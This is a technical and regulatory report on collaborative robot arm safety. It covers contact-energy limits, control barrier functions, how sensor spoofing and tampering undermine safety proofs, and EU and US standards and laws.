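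When a tool with an edge hits a person's hand, the energy limit depends heavily on whether the hand can move away. The limit is 0.02 joules if the hand is trapped and 0.375 joules if it can move. For an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms at the point of contact, these limits correspond to speeds of about 10 and 42 centimetres per second. With a blunt tool, the limit is 0.49 joules in both cases, or about 48 centimetres per second.

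To measure the loss of speed, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary Schunk arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have moved along its path.

| Protection | Progress compared with an unprotected arm | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | 0.09 ms |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 0.12 ms |
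| Stop before any contact, using reachable sets | 59.2% | 0.15 ms |
| SARA shield, assuming every contact traps | 82.3% | 0.36 ms |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 0.41 ms |

The figures are for a blunt tool. People might have behaved differently beside a moving arm, but a test on the real robot gave similar results: 93.7 percent with SARA shield and 55.9 percent with the stop-before-contact method.

Thumm and colleagues also drove the arm into a force-measuring device, five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. None of the forces exceeded its limit. The test is good evidence for the energy calculation, but it doesn't test the sensing because the team entered the position of the simulated body part by hand. In another test, the arm hit pendulums of different weights, and none received more energy than the limit allowed. This evidence is weaker because the lightest pendulum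 would receive only about two thirds of the arm's energy even in a perfectly elastic collision.

### Slowing down before a limit

A control barrier function, h, measures how much room is left before the arm breaks a limit. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the boundary. A filter between the planner and the motors enforces the condition

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The filter leaves a command unchanged if it meets this condition and otherwise replaces it with the closest one that does. Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, describe this as changing the planner's command as little as possible.

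Suppose a joint at angle q must not turn past 60 degrees, so h = 60 − q. If v is the joint's speed, then ḣ = −v and the condition becomes

v ≤ α(60 − q).

With α = 2 per second, if the planner commands 40 degrees per second, the joint moves at that speed until it reaches 40 degrees. At 50 degrees, the filter allows only 20 degrees per second, and at 59 degrees only 2. The remaining distance keeps shrinking but in theory never reaches zero. If an obstacle moves towards the joint at 10 degrees per second, the filter subtracts 10 from the permitted speed, so the joint has to back away when the obstacle is close.

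The joint takes 2.5 seconds instead of 1.5 to move from zero to 59 degrees. With α = 10, it slows down only in the last 4 degrees and loses less than a tenth of a second, but it then has to brake at 400 degrees per second squared instead of 80. If the motor can brake at only 100, the joint overshoots to 64 degrees. *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems* (2020) reports a similar trade-off on a six-joint arm, which moved faster and closer to obstacles as a tuning constant increased. The guarantee held at every setting in that case because the filter's condition accounts for the arm's kinetic energy.

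An arm has infinitely many points that could hit something. Wilkinson and colleagues enforce the condition at sample points on the arm's surface and enlarge every obstacle by the spacing between the points. They prove that this also protects the surface between them. Wider spacing reduces computation, but the larger obstacles leave less free space. In their tests, a spacing of 0.2 or more, presumably in metres, sometimes left no permitted command.

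Engineers often handle such conflicts by letting the filter break a constraint at a high penalty, which weakens the guarantee. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) describes a filter that manages hundreds of constraints at real-time control rates while disturbing the task as little as possible.

A guarantee for an exact h doesn't carry over to an approximate one. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a planner that uses a trained safety function much as h is used. The planner controlled a real seven-joint arm in steps of 0.05 seconds. The arm carried 7.5 kilograms, while the model used in training had a load of 6.8. The arm stayed safe in 80 percent of runs, compared with 30 percent for an ordinary predictive planner and 40 percent for a separate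 safety filter. The paper found no effect from the extra weight, so errors in the trained function may be partly responsible for the failures.

### Keeping the limit while still learning

An adaptive arm has to respect its limits before it knows its load. Suppose the load drags the joint in the previous example towards its limit at an unknown speed d, so that the joint actually turns at v + d. If the engineer knows only that d is at most 10 degrees per second, the filter has to assume the worst:

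v ≤ α(60 − q) − 10.

At 40 degrees, with α = 2, the filter allows 30 degrees per second instead of 40. As the arm moves, the controller discards every value of d that contradicts the measurements. Once it has narrowed the range to between 3 and 5, the filter can allow 35 degrees per second. As long as the measurements are correct to within their stated error, the controller never discards the true value of d, so the limit holds throughout the learning.

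An ordinary adaptive controller uses its best estimate of d instead. If that estimate is zero when d is 10, the joint comes to rest at 65 degrees, 5 degrees past the limit. Ho's bound on a learning controller's worst error also holds only if the disturbance stays within its stated size and the readings are true.

Several methods tested on arms estimate the combined effect of all disturbances instead of separate parameters. In the payload tests in *Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots*, a filter that ignored disturbances left a margin from the limit that varied with the load. Including the estimated disturbance made the margin consistent across loads. Adding a bound on the estimate's error kept h above zero, and the arm still came closer to the limit than with a competing method, so it lost less of its workspace.

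A similar method in *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) kept a simulated four-joint digging arm within its limits under strong unknown disturbances. In *Towards Safe Human-Robot Collaboration Oriented to Collision Handling*, Zhang (2021) designed a controller that adapts its gains and keeps the arm within fixed limits, and tested it in simulation. Simulations can confirm that the mathematics works, but they include only disturbances the researchers thought of.

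A simpler precaution is to set the boundary some distance inside the real limit. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does this for a wall and ceiling, and its filter also accounts for the arm's imperfect tracking.

### Which attack breaks which assumption?

| Assumption | An attack that breaks it | Result in the examples |
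|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings are true | Someone makes the reported angle 8 degrees too low | The joint stops at 68 degrees instead of 60 |
| People move at no more than 1.6 m/s | Someone startles a worker, whose hand moves at 2 m/s | After 0.3 seconds, the hand may be 12 cm outside its reachable set |
| Errors in the model are bounded | Someone alters the records used for learning | The controller discards the true value of d |
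| Code and settings are correct | An intruder changes the tool setting from "edge" to "blunt" | The energy limit for a trapped hand rises about 25-fold |
| The arm obeys its commands | An intruder reverses commands after the filter has checked them | The arm carries out a motion that nobody verified |

The sensor assumption is especially vulnerable because the filter uses the readings to decide whether to act. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) describes false readings that shift the estimated state towards the middle of the safe region, where the filter accepts almost any command. The attacker needs no direct access to a model of the system. If the readings keep showing the example joint at 30 degrees, the filter allows 60 degrees per second even when the joint is already at its limit.

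A check for impossible movements would catch only crude attacks. The software can reject a reading if a person's hand suddenly appears half a metre away. But an attacker can shift the hand's reported position by 48 centimetres over 0.3 seconds without exceeding 1.6 metres per second, the maximum hand speed assumed in the proof.

An attacker can also violate a guarantee's assumptions by changing the arm's surroundings. SARA shield needs a map of everything the arm could trap someone against. If somebody puts a heavy crate on the bench without adding it to the map, the software may classify a trapped hand as free to move. If the arm is holding an edged tool, it may then strike the hand with nearly 19 times the permitted energy.

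The same applies to what the arm carries. *Serving Time* (Brei, Michaux and colleagues, 2023) uses reachable sets to move loose objects safely when friction is uncertain. Suppose the proof assumes a friction coefficient of at least 0.4 between an object and a level tray, which permits a horizontal acceleration of 3.9 metres per second squared. If someone oils the tray and the coefficient falls to 0.1, the object starts to slide when the tray accelerates at about 1 metre per second squared.

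If a controller learns from altered records, it can let a joint move past its limit. In the example with the unknown load, suppose the altered records lead the controller to estimate that d is between −5 and −3, when it is really 10. The filter then adds 3 degrees per second to the speed it allows when it should subtract 10, and the joint comes to rest 6.5 degrees past its limit, even though the live angle reading is correct.

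If an intruder reverses the commands and falsifies the readings to match, as Ueda and Blevins did, the arm appears to be following the original commands, so the filter detects nothing to correct.

SARA shield assumes that people don't actively move into harmful contact, an assumption that can fail even without an attacker. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, moving at 1.6 metres per second, carries about 0.77 joules, which is more than the limit for a blunt contact. A person could therefore exceed the limit by hitting a stationary arm. The shield also mainly limits the initial impact. To reduce the force on a trapped hand afterwards, Thumm and colleagues used a separate reaction, which a force sensor triggers within 100 milliseconds. If someone falsifies that sensor's reading, the arm may stop but keep pressing on the hand.

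### Are proofs worth having?

The argument against relying on proofs is that an adversary can deliberately violate their assumptions, and can read those assumptions in a published proof. Random errors may rarely exceed a bound that an engineer chose from normal measurements, but an attacker can cause larger errors.

A proof covers every disturbance within its model, including the worst sequence and timing an adversary could find, while tests cover only a sample. For example, random testing missed the harmful perception errors that Sadeghi and colleagues found for self-driving cars. If a proof's bounds include errors of that size, an attacker cannot break the guarantee by searching for the worst combination of them.

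Proofs also reduce the number of parts that engineers have to protect. SARA shield makes no assumptions about how the planner chooses motions, so it works even with a learned policy that contains a backdoor. Engineers still have to secure the person sensor, the map, a few settings, the shield's code and the path to the motors. This is a much smaller job than securing the policy, so proofs are worthwhile even against attackers who know them in detail.

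Like any safety function, the shield needs a protected processor and its own sensors. SARA's check took 0.41 milliseconds on a laptop processor, and the robot's control cycle lasted 6 milliseconds, so a processor several times slower could still finish the check in each cycle.

Engineers can also add a margin against small falsifications. If the example joint has a software limit of 50 degrees, an attacker has to falsify its angle by more than 10 degrees to push it past 60. A margin does little against a changed tool setting or a reversed command. Defending against those requires signatures and independent measurements.

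### Including the adversary in the proof

Some researchers include false sensor readings in their models from the start. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) derives conditions under which a system stays safe whatever values the attacker gives to the compromised sensors. The remaining sensors must supply enough information about the system's state. The result also requires a linear system, and a moving arm is not linear. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) develops a filter for flight control under severe sensor spoofing.

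For example, suppose a joint has two angle sensors, one reporting 30 degrees and the other 50, and the attacker controls at most one of them. The filter can't tell which reading is false, but it can choose a speed that is safe for both. With a limit of 60 degrees and α = 2, the highest such speed is 20 degrees per second. The attacker can still stop the joint from advancing by reporting 60. With three sensors, the two true readings would agree, so the filter could identify the false one and the arm could keep working.

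An arm may also be able to choose motions that make attacks easier to detect. Liu, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Secure Trajectory Planning Against Undetectable Spoofing Attacks*, studied this for a mobile robot on a flat surface. A satellite receiver gives the robot's position, and a radio sensor gives its distance from a base station. The attacker can falsify the satellite position and replace the robot's acceleration commands, but can't alter the radio reading.

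The attack stays hidden as long as the robot's true distance from the station matches the planned distance at every moment. For example, if the robot is meant to stand still one unit from the station, the attacker can drive it in a half circle around the station while both sensors report that it hasn't moved.

For any deviation to show up in the radio reading, the planned motion has to use the robot's full acceleration at all times, directly towards or away from the station, and never pass through it. The attacker then needs all the available acceleration to reproduce the expected change in distance, which leaves none for a sideways push. With the satellite receiver alone, no motion is secure, because the attacker can always falsify the position to match the plan.

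Secure motions can reach only some destinations, and they may take longer. In one example, Liu and colleagues list 3.84 time units for the secure route and 1.5 for the fastest. But with the starting speed and acceleration limit they state, any route to the goal would take at least 4 time units, so the example provides little evidence about the size of the delay.

Arms also need a second sensor that the attacker can't alter, and it has to be in the right place. Suppose an intruder reverses an arm's base joint, so that it turns 20 degrees the wrong way. If the gripper is 80 centimetres from the base, a distance sensor at the base gives the same reading whichever way the arm turns. A sensor one metre to the side of the base, at right angles to the arm's starting direction, would measure 1.48 metres instead of the expected 1.05.

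However, constant full acceleration is a poor rule for an arm near people because it leads to high speeds and prevents the arm from approaching a hand gently. A better option is to add sensors that make slow motions observable from several directions. Before anyone comes within reach, the arm could also make a small test movement that each sensor should register.

The method of Liu and colleagues guarantees only that an attack can be detected, and it assumes noise-free sensors. With real sensors, an attacker can hide small deviations in the noise. The arm also keeps moving until the monitor raises an alarm and the brakes stop it. If the gripper moves at half a metre per second and the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to detect a false motion, the gripper travels 5 centimetres before braking begins. The engineer has to increase the clearance around people by the sum of that distance, the braking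 distance and the largest deviation that noise could hide.

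## What do standards and laws require?

Standards and laws set a minimum for how much protection engineers build into an arm. A standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. In the European Union, some standards are "harmonised" with a law, so authorities presume that a machine built to such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

### The robot standard

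ISO 10218 has two parts, both revised in February 2025. Part 1 is for the company that makes the arm, which ISO treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 is for the integrator, who adds the tool, the task and the safeguards. Part 1 does not apply to robots made before it was published, and neither part covers places open to the public.

Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that Part 2 has absorbed ISO/TS 15066, the specification with the distance formula and the limits on contact force, and that this specification will later become a standard of its own. Both parts also have new security requirements. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 robots and robotic devices safety* says those in Part 1 cover cybersecurity only as far as it affects the robot's safety. Part 1 therefore covers an intruder who raises a speed limit but not one who copies a secret program.

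Manufacturers and factory owners use IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems in general. An engineer divides the plant into zones, controls the connections between them and gives each zone a target security level. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources. On an undivided factory network, the first step would be to put the cobots in their own zone. The series also covers installing patches and how suppliers should develop and test their products.

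### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force. Industry groups asked for a delay, but *Neue Regeln für Aufzüge* (2026), an October press release from the lift maker Schindler, still gave the January date.

The regulation has a new section on protection against corruption, meaning unwanted changes to software or data. The manufacturer has to:

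- ensure that connecting another device to the machine does not create a hazard;
- identify the software and data that safety depends on, and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes;
- let the owner see at any time which safety-related software is installed;
- make the machine record evidence of any change to its software or settings, whether or not the change was authorised.

Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties." The ABB controller that Quarta and colleagues broke into would probably have failed these requirements, because it ran software without checking who had written it.

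Further rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must not act outside its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct it at all times. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The rule about the defined task is stricter than a speed limit, because an arm with a backdoor would break it by picking up the wrong box, even if it moved slowly.

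The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only software that keeps learning after sale, or any neural network trained on data, even if nobody changes it afterwards. Cristal Standards (2025) favours a broad reading and reports considerable debate among developers and lawyers.

The answer affects who has to assess the arm, because the list of products that always need an independent assessment includes self-evolving systems only if they use machine learning and perform a safety function.

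| Part of the arm | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Adaptive controller with no safety function | The manufacturer |
| Laser scanner that detects people | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all the requirements; otherwise an independent body |
| Neural network that detects people and keeps learning | An independent body |
| The same network, fixed before sale | Depends on the definition |

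The design rules for self-evolving machines don't mention machine learning, so they could apply to an ordinary adaptive controller. The manufacturer can still assess such a controller without outside help.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers products with digital elements, including most modern robots. Its main requirements apply to products newly placed on the market from 11 December 2027 (Wraneschitz, 2026, *Neue Cyberregeln für vernetzte Geräte*), but its reporting duties are already in force and also cover older products. Since September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The PolyScope flaw became public before these duties began, and even today they would not apply to a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited.

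The AI Act now has little direct effect on robotic arms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the products subject to the Act's full rules for high-risk AI. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the amendment reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

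They must reflect the AI Act's rules on accuracy, human oversight and resistance to attacks such as poisoned training data and misleading inputs. They must also cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* points out that until then, the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply in full, although no harmonised machinery standards on AI exist yet.

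Even the new rules may not cover the software that moves the arm. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that is meant to reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. An adaptive controller or a VLA policy could meet the second condition. But the AI Act classes AI in a product as high-risk only if the product law also requires an independent assessment. A policy without a safety function normally doesn't need one, so it could fall outside the high-risk category even if it can drive the arm into someone's hand.

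### The United States

The US robot standard is nearly the same as the international one. A3 (2025), the US automation industry association, adopted both parts of ISO 10218 in full as R15.06-2025. A3 also added a third part, which Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* describes as safety requirements for using robot cells. The Robot Report dates the complete 403-page document to 29 October 2025. Canada is preparing to publish the same ISO material as its own standard, according to *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025).

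R15.06 is voluntary. OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots and relies on general rules, which require employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, guard dangerous machines, and lock the power off during maintenance. The lockout rule addresses the maintenance work in which most of the deaths Layne studied occurred. OSHA can cite an industry standard as evidence that a hazard was recognised, so an employer who ignores R15.06 takes a legal risk. No federal law requires makers of industrial robots to meet general security requirements, as the CRA does.

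### Who has to reassess an updated cobot?

Suppose an integrator in the EU installs a cobot in March 2027. In January 2028, the robot maker sends an update for the adaptive controller over the network. The arm can now carry heavier parts, but it takes 0.4 seconds to brake instead of 0.3. In the earlier example of a person walking towards an arm, the protective distance grows from 0.89 to 1.10 metres. If nobody changes the scanner's settings, the person will be 21 centimetres too close when the arm starts braking.

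Under the Machinery Regulation, a new assessment is necessary after a "substantial modification". The European Union defines this with three conditions, all of which must be met:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The change makes it necessary to add guards or protective devices that require altering the safety control system, or to take extra measures for stability or strength.

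The manufacturer of the complete installation is usually the integrator, not the robot maker. If the integrator had not planned for the update, the update meets the first two conditions. The third is doubtful, because enlarging the scanner's field changes a setting but adds no device. The update might therefore leave people unprotected without counting as a substantial modification. If the cell has no room for a larger field and needs a new gate connected to the safety controls, the update meets the third condition.

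Whoever substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must reassess the machine before it returns to service. If the modification is a network update, the responsible party could be the robot maker that sent it or the factory that agreed to install it. The regulation does not specify which, so their contract should state who is responsible.

| Rules | What triggers a reassessment | Who is responsible |
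|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | A substantial modification | Whoever carries it out |
| EU rules on work equipment | A modification that could make the equipment unsafe | The employer |
| CRA | A change that affects compliance with its security requirements, or changes the intended purpose | The manufacturer, or another company that modifies the product and supplies it |
| US workplace rules | No specific trigger, but the employer must control recognised hazards | The employer |

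The employer's duty is the most useful here because it does not depend on whether the scanner needs a new device. But employers can act only if the robot maker tells them that the braking time has changed. The safest procedure is for the maker to list every change that could affect stopping time, force or reach, and for the employer to keep the old version until someone has measured the arm's stopping distance with the new version.

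The CRA uses a different test. This cobot reached the market before December 2027, so the main requirements apply to it only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Lengthening its braking time might not count as a substantial modification, but an update that opens a new network connection could. A patch that only closes a security hole normally doesn't trigger a reassessment under either EU law, so owners have little legal reason to postpone it.

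### Does anyone have to test against an attacker?

Part 4-1 of IEC 62443 comes closest to requiring suppliers to test an arm against physical interference, such as a carton placed in front of its camera or a magnetic sticker on a part. It asks suppliers to model threats and carry out penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the product. But the standard is voluntary, and its tests concern software and networks, so a supplier could pass them without trying either kind of interference.

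The CRA will require manufacturers to test the security of their products regularly, but it does not prescribe a method. Under the Machinery Regulation, machinery must resist foreseeable attacks, but manufacturers do not have to simulate one. The AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, a category not designed for robot policies.

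The Machinery Regulation's wording is nevertheless broad enough to include attacks through the arm's surroundings, because it refers to external influences and malicious attempts by third parties without limiting these to networks. Manufacturers will also find it harder to call an attack unforeseeable once researchers have published it and tried it on a real arm. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards while harmonised ones are missing, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. This advice is a good reason to test known attacks even without an explicit duty to do so.

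### Can an arm that changes itself stay certified?

An arm can stay certified if its manufacturer assesses the full range of permitted changes in advance. For example, if the manufacturer has tested the arm throughout an approved payload range of 0 to 3 kilograms, the controller can revise its payload estimate within that range thousands of times a day without a new assessment. The AI Act applies the same principle to high-risk systems that keep learning. They do not need another assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one.

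This works less well for a learned policy that a manufacturer retrains on recordings from many factories, because its parameters have no such range. A manufacturer could describe the planned changes broadly, but would then have to show that the arm is safe whatever the policy learns. It is more practical to certify a fixed safety layer and treat each retrained policy as a new version.

The Machinery Regulation requires a log of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload, and data on the decisions of certain self-evolving safety systems to be kept for one year. Neither rule clearly covers what an ordinary adaptive controller has learned, so after an accident, investigators might know which software was running but have no record of the mass or stiffness the controller had estimated.

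### Cost and delay

Machine builders object mainly to complying twice. The Machinery Regulation's security requirements begin less than eleven months before the CRA's, so a manufacturer may have to redesign and validate the same product for each. CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) estimates €250,000 for project management, documentation, software design and double validation, and €300,000 for the move to production, across up to 30 machine ranges. These figures come from industry groups seeking a delay, and they don't show what it would cost to reassess one updated cobot.

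CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) adds that the requirements are unclear and that the relevant standards were not expected until late 2026. IBF Solutions lists one of these, prEN 50742 on protection against corruption, among the standards manufacturers were waiting for. *Updated joint industry position on cybersecurity provisions* (2026) also cites a shortage of security specialists and asks the Commission to postpone the requirements to December 2027.

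The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) rejected industry's arguments for delay, saying companies had known for years that machines with remote access would have to be secure. It also opposed a proposal to start some conformity assessments 24 months after the Commission had settled the matter in a guide, because nobody knew when the guide would be ready.

Industry has a stronger case on standards than on timing. Without an agreed standard, two manufacturers can interpret "adequately protected" differently, and neither can be sure an authority will accept its interpretation. But the regulation has been public since 2023, and manufacturers don't need prEN 50742 to implement signed software, access controls and change logs. Much of that work would also count towards the CRA, so a manufacturer that designs for both laws now can avoid duplicating some of it.
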